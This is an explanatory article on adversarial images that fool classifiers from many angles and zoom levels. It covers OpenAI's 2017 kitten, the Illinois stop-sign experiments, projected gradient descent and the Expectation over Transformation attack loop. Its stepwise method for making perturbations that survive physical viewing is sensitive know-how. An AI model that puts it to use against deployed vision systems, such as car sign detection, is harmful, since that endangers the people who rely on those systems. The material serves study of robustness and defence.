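# Adversarial images that fool a classifier from many angles and at many zoom levels

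## The kitten picture and the terms needed to read it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the attacker slightly changes the pixels of a photograph, so that a person still recognises what it shows but the model labels it as something else. On 17 July 2017 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, published *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017). It showed an altered photograph of a tabby cat that Google's image classifier, Inception v3, labelled "desktop computer". The label stayed wrong while Athalye zoomed, turned and shifted the picture.

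Athalye tested the picture with random zooms, rotations and shifts, and added noise and changes in average brightness. In a simpler version, he varied only the zoom and could get the same effect by altering only the cat's pixels. Quartz, which covered the post that week, described a printed copy of the kitten that was classified as "monitor" or "desktop computer" from several angles and as the picture moved closer or farther away.

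The post was a reply to *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, a paper that a University of Illinois group had released a few days earlier. In it, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that a moving car is hard to fool because its camera photographs a road sign from many distances and angles. An alteration that works at one distance fails at most others, they said, so the car would misread the sign only briefly and get it right in most frames. They left open whether anybody could construct an example that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions. If nobody could, they saw a good prospect that adversarial examples would turn out to be only a curiosity.

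OpenAI took five days to respond to the Illinois result, by Quartz's count. Athalye told the outlet that his group had reproduced the result "in a sense" and had then wanted to know whether a determined attacker could overcome the limitation it described. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University, an early researcher on these attacks, told Quartz that a more sophisticated attacker would craft a pattern that worked from several angles. David Forsyth, who co-wrote the Illinois paper, said that it had examined a small question and that the right conclusion was "more research is needed". The kitten picture shows that such an image can exist, but the demonstration did not involve a car.

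### What the classifier computes

Inception v3 takes in a square picture of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives the photograph as a list of 268,203 numbers. It outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each label in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs it was trained on. Some of these labels are very specific, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever" and "tabby cat". The 1,000 numbers are all positive and add up to one, and researchers read them as probabilities. They are usually written P(y | x), the probability of label y given picture x.

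The classifier "calls" the cat a desktop computer when the number for "desktop computer" is the largest of the thousand. The second-largest number may be much smaller or nearly equal.

The network was good by the standards of its day. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced it, reports that on the usual ImageNet test the top-ranked label was wrong for 21.2% of pictures, and the right label was missing from the top five for 5.6%. An adversarial example differs from these ordinary mistakes in that somebody engineered the error, starting from a picture the network had classified correctly.

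### Perturbation, budget and target label

The original photograph is x, the altered one is x′, and the perturbation is x′ − x, the difference between their values at each pixel. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported a surprising finding about deep networks: changes a person could hardly perceive made a network misclassify a picture. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different photographs. Researchers are still trying to explain these results. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same observation, that x and x′ can look identical and yet get different labels.

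"Small" needs a number, and the number is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). It is the most by which any single pixel value may change:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, for every pixel value i

If ε is 0.05 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, each value may move up or down by up to 0.05. Image files commonly store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so this is about 13 steps (0.05 × 255 = 12.75). A red value of 100, for example, must stay between roughly 87 and 113. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all 268,203 values by the full amount at once.

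A budget is an imperfect stand-in for "looks the same". *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require the change to be invisible, and calls the belief that it does a common misunderstanding. Its example is OpenAI's cat, which acquired features that look somewhat like a computer when it was made robust to zoom and rotation.

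The target label is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. Some attacks have no target and succeed with any error. OpenAI's had one, which makes it a stronger demonstration. A network that was only confused by a damaged picture would presumably give many different wrong labels as the picture turned, but the network OpenAI attacked kept giving one label, chosen in advance from a thousand. If "desktop computer" was also the target for the printed kitten, the views classified as "monitor" were errors but missed the target.

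### The attacker's problem, for one view

With these terms the task can be written down. For a single, fixed view of the picture, the attacker wants the x′ that solves this:

maximise log P(target | x′)

subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, for every pixel value i

The picture with the highest P also has the highest log P, since log P rises whenever P does. The attacker uses the logarithm because training these networks already involves log-probabilities, so the same software can be reused.

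The attacker decides how to change the pixels using the gradient, a list with one entry per pixel value that gives the rate at which log P(target) would rise if that value went up a little. With 268,203 values to set, trying pictures at random would be hopeless. Training also uses gradients, but it keeps the pictures fixed and changes the network's internal weights, which the attack leaves unchanged.

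OpenAI's February 2017 post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* explains why the probabilities matter to an attacker. Suppose the output is 99.9% "airplane" and 0.1% "cat". A slight change to the picture shifts those figures, and the attacker can use the shift to work out which changes raise the probability of "cat". If the system returned only the word "airplane", a slight change would leave the output the same and the attacker would learn nothing.

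An attack by someone who can compute the model's gradients is a white-box attack. NIST, the US standards agency, maintains a taxonomy of attacks in which the term implies full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data (NIST, 2025). NIST calls these assumptions very strong and says the main reason to make them is to test a system against the worst case. Anyone could download the trained Inception v3 network and compute its gradients. A carmaker might not make its network available, and we can't tell from the cat picture alone how well an attacker would do without the gradients.

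### Projected gradient descent

The method that Athalye names for solving the problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name is slightly off for this use, since the attacker climbs towards a higher probability; "descent" refers to the loss, which is −log P(target) and falls as the probability rises. Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, gives the procedure with working code. It starts from the unaltered photograph, x′ = x, and repeats two operations:

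1. x′ ← x′ + α · ∇ log P(target | x′)
2. x′ ← clip(x′, x − ε, x + ε)

The first moves every pixel value a little in the direction that favours the target, with α setting the size of the step. The second, the "projection", moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the nearest permitted one. If a value started at 100 with an allowance of 13, and the step took it to 120, it goes back to 113. The code also keeps every value between 0 and 1 so the result is still a valid image. Then the program recomputes the gradient, since the best direction is generally different for the new picture.

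In the guide's first run, Athalye gave a cat picture the target "guacamole" and a budget of 2/255, or two brightness levels. The probability of "guacamole" rose quickly, from about 1.5% at step 10 to 56% at step 20, 97% at step 30 and 99% at step 100. These probabilities are converted from the losses the program prints. He describes the finished picture as visually indistinguishable from the original.

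*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a slightly different version of PGD. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value takes a step of the same length, and it pushes the picture away from its true label rather than towards a chosen one. It brings the picture back within the budget in the same way.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the best x′, because the probability has many separate peaks within the budget and PGD climbs whichever one is near. Mądry and colleagues tested this on networks for two standard sets of small images, restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, so they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. The images they tested were much smaller than the cat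 picture. Missing the best x′ matters less to an attacker, who needs only one that works, than to a defender, who has to rule out every x′ within the budget.

The problem above requires a high probability only for x′ itself, without any zoom or rotation. A transformation is any operation applied to the altered picture before it reaches the classifier, and a view is the picture the classifier receives after one particular transformation. The formula therefore covers one view and puts no condition on the rest. OpenAI addressed this with a method called Expectation over Transformation, which raises the average success over many randomly transformed copies of the same picture.

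### More than one cat

Several adversarial cat images date from these months, and they are easy to mix up. The one in the OpenAI post has the target "desktop computer" and no stated budget. The first version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, by Athalye and Sutskever (2017), also starts from a tabby cat and attacks Inception v3, but its target is "oil filter", which they say they chose arbitrarily, and its budget is ε = 0.05. The target is "guacamole" in Athalye's guide and again in labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), from the end of October.

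The figure of 13 brightness levels describes the oil-filter cat, and applying it to the desktop-computer cat would be a guess, though a reasonable one. Even for the oil-filter cat, the figure rests on an assumption, because Athalye and Sutskever give 0.05 without naming the pixel scale. Athalye's guide uses pixel values from 0 to 1, and on that scale 0.05 is about 13 levels. The guide's code then rescales the pixels to a range from −1 to 1 before they enter the network. If the 0.05 refers to that wider scale, the allowance would be only about 6 levels. Unlike the 2018 comment on the computer-like cat, the paper describes its zoom-tolerant picture as imperceptibly altered, but the two descriptions concern different pictures and need not conflict.

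### What the press made of it

Some of the coverage misreported the result in a way that is easy to believe. In *This Kitten Highlights the A.I. Flaw Holding Autonomous Cars Back*, an article for Inverse, Patel reported that an attacker could make an algorithm mislabel "an entire collection of images all at once". The collection consists of views of one altered picture. The confusion seems to begin where Patel summarizes the Illinois argument as a claim that a hacker would have to tamper with many images taken from different angles and distances. The attacker alters the object once, and the camera produces the many images by moving. An alteration that fools a classifier when added to many different photographs is a separate matter, and OpenAI did not claim to have made one.

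OpenAI changed the picture of the cat and left Inception v3's weights as they were. In NIST's terms this is evasion, which alters the input to a finished model, as distinct from poisoning, which corrupts the model or its data during training. Patel also imagined someone inserting "a flaw like this" into a car's algorithm, and suggested antivirus software as part of the answer. A virus scan of the classifier would find nothing to remove in this case, because OpenAI had not inserted anything into it.

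The article's third error is to present PGD as a method for finding flaws in an image before they fool the algorithm. PGD is the attacker's optimiser, and it produced the altered cat. The mistake may have arisen because defenders run PGD too. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. But defenders run it to attack their own models, and it does not check incoming pictures for tampering.

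Boing Boing's *Techniques for reliably fooling AI machine-vision classifiers* (2017) was closer, mainly because it quoted the post at length, but it used the phrase "image-presentation techniques" even though the trick lies in the pixels and works however the picture is presented. WonderHowTo's *Today's Top News* (2017) credited the Illinois paper to Cornell and reversed the central point, reporting that zooming in on an object by a factor as small as 1.002 deceives the network. In OpenAI's post, applying that zoom to an ordinary adversarial cat restores the correct label, "tabby cat".

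## Why an ordinary adversarial image fails when zoomed or turned

Athalye accepts the Illinois group's observation but disputes its conclusion. His own ordinary adversarial cat, made for a single view, stops fooling the classifier when zoomed by a factor of just 1.002, a change far too small to see. If the zoom is centred, a pixel at the edge of Inception v3's 299-pixel-wide input is about 149.5 pixels from the middle, so it moves by 149.5 × 0.002, or roughly 0.3 of a pixel, and pixels nearer the middle move less. Software can't store pixels at fractional positions, so it computes each new value by blending neighbouring old ones.

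Turning the picture has the same effect. In his guide, Athalye rotated the first "guacamole" cat by 22.5 degrees and found that it no longer fooled the network. A much smaller turn was enough for a single photograph of a Labrador in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (Gurbaxani and Mishra, 2018). The photograph had been altered so that a network called it "tennis ball" with 76% probability, but after a rotation of one degree the network labeled it "Labrador retriever" again. On the 224-pixel image, one degree moves the edges by about two pixels. After a single row was cropped, "tennis ball" was still the top label, at 50%, and cropping slightly more changed the label to "golden retriever", another breed of dog.

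Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures to attack Inception v3. They then shifted, scaled or rotated the altered pictures and measured the network's average loss on the true label, which is high when the attack is working. The loss was highest with no transformation and fell as the transformation grew, as one would expect when the optimiser was given only the untransformed picture. Athalye and Sutskever found the same narrowness when they optimised one image for five zoom levels at once (1x, 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x). The image fooled the network at those five levels but failed in between.

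### Moved objects and moved perturbations

Athalye and Sutskever trace the claim that transformations undo adversarial examples to the Illinois paper and an older one, *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), by Luo, Boix and colleagues, which offers an explanation. Luo and colleagues gave a network only part of an altered picture, cropped to a region containing the object and enlarged to the network's input size, so that the object changed both position and scale. They called this a foveation, by analogy with the way the eye fixes on one spot.

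Their explanation starts from the score that a network gives a label just before it converts its scores into probabilities. Near a picture whose object the network recognises, they argue, this score is roughly linear in the pixels. A small perturbation δ then changes the score by about w·δ, the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by a weight. The attacker chooses the sign of each change according to its weight, so that a very large number of tiny contributions all change the score in the same direction.

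A deep network is roughly linear near a given picture because most of its units pass on a positive signal unchanged and output zero for a negative one. A small enough change to the picture leaves the same units switched on, and with that set of units fixed, the network only multiplies and adds. Luo and colleagues confirmed that this holds only locally. Close to the photograph, a straight line fitted the scores well. But when they fed the network the perturbation alone, the resulting score had no relation to the perturbation's effect when added to the photograph.

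Cropping and resizing are linear operations too, so cropping the altered picture gives the cropped original plus the cropped perturbation. If T stands for the crop,

f(T(x + δ)) ≈ w·T(x) + w·T(δ)

The first term is the score of the object in its new position. The network was trained on objects at many positions and scales, so this term should change little. The second term is the contribution of the moved perturbation. The training pictures contain nothing that looks like δ, and the attacker matched δ to the weights only in its original position. Once the crop moves δ, its positive and negative values no longer line up with the weights, and much of the sum cancels. Luo and colleagues measured the two terms separately and found that the perturbation's term changed more than the object's.

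The formula uses the same weights w for the original picture and a cropped one, but the two differ greatly, pixel for pixel, so the weights may not apply to both. It may be safer to say that each view has its own weights and that δ was fitted to those of one view, which leads to the same prediction.

They report a large recovery. AlexNet, the oldest of the three networks they tested, had the right label among its top five for 78.4% of unaltered pictures. Under attack the figure was 0.5%, and after cropping to the object it was 78.0%. GoogLeNet recovered from 1.0% to 83.1%, and VGG from 0.6% to 82.6%. Removing the background helps recognition even without an attack, so it might explain part of the recovery. To rule that out, they also attacked pictures already cropped to the object, then shifted the crop slightly. AlexNet's accuracy again rose, from 1.8% to 76.8%.

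However, Luo and colleagues made these attacks with an algorithm designed to find the smallest perturbation that pushed the right label out of the top five, so almost any loss of effect would bring the label back. With a perturbation of fixed size, averaging 5.3 brightness levels per pixel and still hard to see, cropping raised AlexNet's accuracy from 12% to only 54%. The crops also followed boxes that people had drawn around the objects. When a program chose the regions instead, AlexNet's accuracy recovered to 71% on images with the smallest perturbations.

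Luo and colleagues also measured how much larger a perturbation has to be to cause an error after the crop. In their text, the factor is about 5 for one attack and between 5 and 8 for another, which used only the sign of each gradient entry. Their table partly disagrees. For cropping to the object, it lists 5 to 6 for the sign attack but 14 to 26 for the other. In the linear picture, a factor of 5 would mean that the crop left about a fifth of the perturbation's effect. The crop therefore greatly weakened these perturbations without eliminating their effect, and an attacker who can make larger changes to the image could make up some of the loss.

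### An illustration with 1,000 pixels

A made-up classifier shows how a small shift can do so much damage. Suppose its score for the attacker's target label is a weighted sum of 1,000 pixels in a row, with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01. He adds 0.01 where the weight is +1 and subtracts 0.01 where it is −1. Each change raises the score by 0.01, so the score rises by 10 in total. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, and would typically move the score up or down by about 0.3.

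If the perturbation shifts by one pixel while the weights stay fixed, each value is multiplied by a weight of the opposite sign. The contribution goes from 10 to −10, so the perturbation now works against the attacker. If the perturbation shifts by half a pixel, software replaces each value with the average of two neighbours, one at +0.01 and the other at −0.01, so it becomes zero everywhere.

Suppose instead that the weights come in blocks, ten of +1 followed by ten of −1, and that the attacker again matches them. The score still rises by 10. After a shift of one pixel, nine pixels in every block still match and one does not, so each block contributes (9 − 1) × 0.01 and the 100 blocks together contribute 8. In general, for blocks of b pixels and a shift of s pixels (up to b), what remains is

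10 × (1 − 2s/b)

A perturbation made of broad blotches therefore tolerates movements that wipe out a pixel-by-pixel pattern, but a shift of five pixels still reduces the effect of the ten-pixel blocks to zero. Broad blotches alone would not keep an image adversarial after a fivefold zoom or a 45-degree rotation.

For a zoom of 1.002, the formula gives a shift of 0.3 of a pixel at the edge of the picture, where the alternating pattern keeps 4 of its 10 points and the blocks keep 9.4. The centre doesn't move, so the alternating pattern keeps about 7 points on average across the whole width. A fine checkerboard would keep about half its effect, because the zoom also blends it vertically. These losses alone don't explain why the cat's perturbation fails. Either the attack only barely fooled the classifier at the original size, or the real network reacts more sharply to tiny displacements than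 a weighted sum does.

Some evidence suggests that real networks do react sharply. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that shifting an unaltered photograph by one pixel can change a modern network's output. The paper attributes this to subsampling, in which a network keeps only some of the values in a layer, for instance every second one. A one-pixel shift changes which values it keeps. When the researchers read a label off the early layers, the shift altered it less than 5% of the time, but the output became less stable in deeper layers. Luo and colleagues' premise that networks tolerate moved objects therefore needs qualifying. The tolerance seems to hold on average, since cropping unaltered pictures didn't lower accuracy in their tests, but it can fail for a given picture.

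Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, tested something close to the made-up shift on handwritten digits. They took 10,000 altered digits that a small network misread and moved each one pixel to the right. The network then read 65% of them correctly. Cropping one row and one column and resizing brought the figure to 78%. These digits are only 28 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift is much larger relative to the image than the cat's shift of 0.3 pixels in 299. The same shift also lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 99% to 95%. As with Luo and colleagues, the attack had stopped at the smallest perturbation that caused an error.

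### Why attacks produce fine patterns

Ordinary attacks rarely find broad patterns, which may survive movement better. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that unrestricted searches end almost exclusively in high-frequency solutions, meaning patterns that change from one pixel to the next, even though coarse adversarial patterns are also abundant. Part of the reason must be that there are far more fine patterns to choose from, since a picture has a hundred times as many pixels as ten-by-ten blocks. The single-view problem also doesn't penalise fine patterns.

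*Guessing Smart* (2018) says that spatial transforms often dampen high-frequency patterns, and that the robust images by Athalye and his colleagues seem at first glance to contain very little high-frequency noise. Stronger support comes from *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), which tested leading defences for ImageNet networks and found them roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models were. It attributes this to the defences' reliance on perturbations being high-frequency.

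Some perturbations survive a transformation they were not designed to withstand, and how far a transformation moves the pixels is a poor guide to how much it weakens an attack. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, randomly mirrored perturbed images in one test. Although the perturbations had not been prepared for this, the attack's success rate changed by at most 7.9 percentage points at a budget of 16/255. Mirroring moves most pixels a long way, but it puts each pixel's value exactly in another pixel's position, without blending. The test also concerned attacks meant to work on detectors other than those used to make them, and such attacks may depend less on exact pixel values.

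### Photographs of printed pictures

Printing a picture and photographing it combines many small transformations. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tried this with Inception v3, the same network that OpenAI later attacked. They printed altered photographs on office paper, photographed the sheets with a phone, and gave the photographs to the classifier. To measure the damage they introduced the destruction rate:

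destruction rate = (images labelled correctly when clean, wrongly when altered, and correctly again after the transformation) / (images labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when altered)

A destruction rate of 0% means that every successful attack survived the transformation, and 100% means that the transformation restored the right label every time. An attack does not count as destroyed if the image changes from one wrong label to another, even if the attacker wanted the first label.

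How many attacks survived being photographed depended heavily on how Kurakin and colleagues made the perturbation. Their "fast" method takes one step, changing every pixel value by the full budget in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. With a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255, photographing destroyed only 12.5% of these attacks. Their most refined method took many small steps towards the label that the network considered least likely. Photographing destroyed between 72% and 90% of those attacks, depending on the budget. They suggest that iterative methods rely on subtler patterns, which the camera is more likely to spoil.

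In a second set of trials, they kept only pictures that the network had mislabelled with at least 80% probability before printing. This helped the fast method but not the iterative ones. At the budget of 16 levels, the fast method's destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1%, while that of one iterative method rose from 40% to 60%. The rise surprised them, and they attributed it to "co-adaptations", fine adjustments between pixels that raise the probability in one exact view but do not survive a photograph. Each trial used about a hundred pictures, so differences of a few points mean little, but a 20-point rise is harder to dismiss.

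They also applied simpler transformations by computer, and the results fit the weighted-sum explanation fairly well. Changing the brightness or contrast leaves the pluses and minuses where they are. These changes destroyed fewer than 5% of the attacks made by two of the methods and fewer than 20% of those made by the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression change individual pixel values or mix neighbouring ones, and they destroyed as many as 80% to 90% of the attacks made by the iterative methods.

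The photographs show less about angle and zoom than they seem to, though. Kurakin and colleagues held the phone roughly straight above the page. They had also printed a QR code in each corner, and their software used the codes to warp every photograph back into a flat square before cropping out the pictures and returning them to their original size. This undid most of the zoom and rotation that the camera had introduced, leaving the effects of ink, lighting, lens and small alignment errors. Road signs have no such marks around them, so a car's software could not correct its images in this way.

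### Stop signs at two distances

Lu and colleagues used the destruction rate from Kurakin and colleagues, but objected that the earlier tests had ignored distance and angle. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector, which has to find the objects in a scene as well as name them. They photographed 180 stop signs from a car, cropped the first 100 to the sign, and altered each with three attacks: the fast method, an iterative version of it, and L-BFGS, an optimiser that looks for a small perturbation. They let the fast method change pixel values by up to 51 brightness levels out of 255, which is easily visible, so that any failure couldn't be blamed on too small a perturbation.

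They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Since the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. As a check, they made a second batch from 30 other signs, with attacks aimed at a traffic-sign classifier, but ran YOLO on these prints as well. The second batch therefore also tests transfer, the success of an adversarial example against a model it was not made for.

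| Printed signs | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, unaltered | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast method | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Second batch, unaltered | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Fast method | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative method | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
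| L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

Their central example is the iterative attack on the detector, whose destruction rate rises from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They conclude that distance corrupts the perturbation. This is consistent with the earlier discussion, because from farther away each camera pixel averages over a larger patch of the print, which smooths out a fine pattern.

The detection rates make the result look weaker. YOLO detected 29% of these altered signs from nearby and 27% from farther off, so detection did not improve with distance. Its detection rate for unaltered signs, however, fell from 65% to 28%. The two destruction rates match 21 signs out of 65 and 24 out of 28. From 1.5 metres, the perturbation did almost no harm because YOLO already missed most signs without it. Those misses would still matter to a driver, who needs the car to detect the sign.

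One row shows the opposite trend. When the fast method was used against the classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as the camera moved back, so distance helped the attack. Lu and colleagues think that the perturbations made for the classifier were coarser and so easier to make out from afar, and they argue that each perturbation works best at some particular distance. The samples were very small, since the rates are consistent with 14 signs out of 20 and 2 out of 9. Still, if this explanation is right, the experiment unintentionally produced perturbations that work better from farther away.

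The group also tested printed signs from a moving car. They cut larger signs from posters, though still smaller than real ones, and fixed them to an actual stop sign. They mounted a camera on the car's windscreen and ran YOLO on two frames a second as they approached. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. The one clear error was a "sports ball" label that lasted two frames, or about a second, which the group attributes to low resolution and YOLO's ordinary mistakes. They don't report how many frames or approaches they tested. They explain the result by saying that the camera never came close enough to pick up the perturbation, so the test is evidence about fine patterns seen from a distance.

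The evidence on viewing angle comes from one poster in a laboratory. With the camera about 20 centimetres away, YOLO labelled the altered sign "toilet" from one angle and "stop sign" from every other. Lu and colleagues call this a simple experiment and leave a thorough one to later work.

They also name a weakness in their attack, which pushed all of YOLO's output numbers towards zero. Those numbers include the positions of boxes as well as the confidence in each label, so much of the perturbation went into changing numbers that had nothing to do with stop signs. They planned to try attacking only the "stop sign" confidence, which might have been stronger.

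### From failed attacks to safe cars

The argument of Lu and colleagues for not worrying can be set out in four steps:

1. An adversarial perturbation misleads the detector only within a limited range of distances and angles.
2. A car that approaches a sign photographs it from many distances and angles.
3. So the car will recognise the sign in most frames.
4. A rolling majority vote, in which the car accepts whatever most of the recent frames show, will therefore give the right answer.

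Nobody disputes the second step. The third needs the extra assumption that the detector would recognise an unaltered sign in most frames, but the experiment's baseline was only 28% at 1.5 metres. A better detector might meet that assumption, so this is a fault of the experiment more than of the argument.

The fourth step depends on how many frames the attacker can spoil. If frames go wrong independently and 40% of them are wrong, a vote over 25 frames is wrong about 15% of the time. If 60% are wrong, the vote is wrong about 85% of the time. Voting therefore helps against an attack that works in a minority of views, but makes errors more likely once the attack works in a majority. Frames from a moving car aren't independent, and Lu and colleagues observe that adversarial effects are consistent while ordinary detector errors are random, which would make a successful attack harder to outvote.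 They expect many of the early frames, taken from far away, to be correct because attacks are weaker at a distance, but the fast method's perturbations in their second batch did more damage from the greater distance.

The argument then depends on its first step, which can mean two things. It may mean that the perturbations made so far, each for a single view, fail in most other views. The experiments support this reasonably well, with exceptions. Or it may mean that no perturbation within the budget can succeed in most views. Security requires this second claim, because an attacker can look for the exceptions. Failed single-view attacks can't establish it, however many there are, because optimising for one view does not favour images that work in the others, even if many such images exist.

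Lu and colleagues saw the difference, so they left the second claim as an open question. They add that a successful construction should teach researchers a good deal about how deep networks represent patterns. Their title overstates what they can conclude while that question is open. Graese and colleagues had gone further the year before. They called adversarial examples "an academic curiosity, not a security threat" for systems that read text, based on attacks that did not account for a shift. Gurbaxani and Mishra drew a similar conclusion from three standard attacks in 2018, after Athalye and Sutskever had published their attack.

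Kurakin and colleagues, however, treated their success rates as a minimum, because they had done nothing to make their images keep fooling the classifier after being photographed. They expected later attacks to do better by modelling the transformation while constructing the image, as Expectation over Transformation does.

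## How one image is optimised to fool the classifier in many views

Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, changes one thing in the attacker's single-view problem. The attacker still alters one picture x′, aims at a target label and stays within a budget ε. But he no longer maximises the log-probability of the target for x′ itself. He maximises its average over many views of x′:

maximise E[log P(target | t(x′))], with t drawn at random from T

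subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, for every pixel value i

Here t is one transformation, such as a zoom by 1.3 combined with a turn of 10 degrees, and t(x′) is the resulting view. T is a probability distribution over transformations, which fixes their ranges and how often each value comes up. E, the expectation, is the average over all possible draws from T. The attacker chooses T by guessing how the picture will be transformed before it reaches the classifier.

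In OpenAI's post, Athalye describes this method as an attack on a large ensemble of classifiers, each of which randomly rescales its input before labelling it. This is equivalent to fooling one classifier in many views, because each zoom followed by Inception v3 is itself a classifier that maps a picture to 1,000 probabilities.

The paper on EOT changed a lot between versions. Athalye and Sutskever wrote the first version in July 2017. Athalye wrote a workshop version later that year and the 2018 conference version with Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok.

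### What the attacker averages

An attacker mostly cares about the share of views to which the classifier gives the target label, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues call the image's adversariality. Gradients can't raise this share directly, because a slight change to a pixel usually leaves every label the same. Such a change does alter the average log-probability of the target label, so the attacker maximises that instead.

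Adversariality and average log-probability can rank images differently. Suppose one image gets a target probability of 0.6 in each of ten views. Its adversariality is 100%, and its average log-probability is −0.51. A second image gets 0.99 in nine views but only 0.01 in the tenth, where the classifier picks another label. Its adversariality is 90%, but its average log-probability is slightly higher, at −0.47, so an attacker who follows the formula would choose it. If the tenth view had given 0.001, the average would have dropped to −0.70, and the attacker would have chosen the first image. The logarithm therefore penalises a view more heavily the worse it fails, but it does not ensure that every view succeeds.

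### The gradient of an average

Projected gradient descent needs a gradient, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. With two views, the attacker maximises half of the first log-probability plus half of the second. If raising a pixel value slightly increases the first at a rate of 3 and the second at a rate of 1, the average increases at a rate of 2. The same rule holds for any number of views and, under mild conditions, for a whole distribution:

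∇ E[log P(target | t(x′))] = E[∇ log P(target | t(x′))]

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies this identity to classifiers that randomly transform their own input as a defence.

T usually contains infinitely many transformations, so at each step the attacker draws a few at random and averages their gradients. This estimate of the average over T is noisy but unbiased, so its errors tend to cancel over many steps.

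The attacker can change only the pixels of x′, so he must convert each view's gradient into a gradient for those pixels. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues write their two-dimensional transformations as t(x) = Ax + b, where A moves and blends pixels and b adds a constant, such as extra brightness. Suppose a rotation makes one pixel of the view from 70% of an original pixel and 30% of its neighbour. If the gradient at the view's pixel is 5, it adds 3.5 to the gradient at the first original pixel and 1.5 to the gradient at the neighbour. The full gradient at each original pixel is the sum of these contributions from all the view pixels that contain part of it.

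The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Start from the unaltered photograph, x′ = x.
2. Draw n transformations at random from T.
3. Apply each one to x′ and run the classifier on the n views.
4. For each view, compute the gradient of log P(target) and carry it back through the transformation to the pixels of x′.
5. Average the n gradients.
6. Move x′ a small step along the average.
7. Return any pixel value that exceeds the budget to the nearest permitted value, and keep every value between 0 and 1.
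8. Discard the n transformations and go back to step 2.

If T contains only the transformation that leaves the picture unchanged, the loop is ordinary PGD. Otherwise each step takes about n times as much computation, because the classifier processes n views. For solid objects, where each view is a computer rendering, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged over 40 views per step and saved time by reusing up to 32 of them in the next step.

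### Two pixels and two views

To see what the averaging does, suppose a picture has only two pixels, and the gradient of the target's score is (3, −1) in the first view and (1, 2) in the second. Increasing the first pixel raises the score in both views. Increasing the second lowers the score in the first view and raises it in the second. The attacker takes sign steps, which move each pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of its gradient entry.

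An attacker who considers only the first view raises the first pixel and lowers the second. This changes the score by 3ε + ε = 4ε in the first view and by ε − 2ε = −ε in the second, so the step makes the attack worse in the second view.

If the attacker averages the two gradients, he gets (2, 0.5). Both entries are positive, so he raises both pixels. The first view's score rises by 3ε − ε = 2ε, half as much as when he ignored the second view, and the second view's score rises by ε + 2ε = 3ε.

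Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues report that an image generally needs a larger perturbation to fool the classifier under a wider range of transformations. For example, an image that must fool it only under rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller perturbation than one that must also fool it under shifts and rescaling.

### One zoom, five zooms and the whole range

Suppose an attacker wants one image to fool the classifier at every zoom from 1x to 5x. Ordinary PGD at 1x optimises the image only for that zoom. The attacker might instead average the loss over five fixed zooms (1x, 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x), or draw new zooms at random from the whole range at every step, as EOT does.

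At 5x zoom, the classifier receives only the middle 4% of the picture, if the zoom is centred and the view keeps its size. Those pixels have to produce the target label both when they fill the view and when the whole picture is visible.

Averaging over the five fixed zooms may produce an image that doesn't fool the classifier at zooms between them, such as 2.5x, because the objective doesn't include those zooms. With so many pixel values to set, the attacker can find patterns that work at exactly the five chosen zooms. Every step uses the same five views, so changes that help at exactly 2x keep accumulating even if they do nothing at 1.9x or 2.1x.

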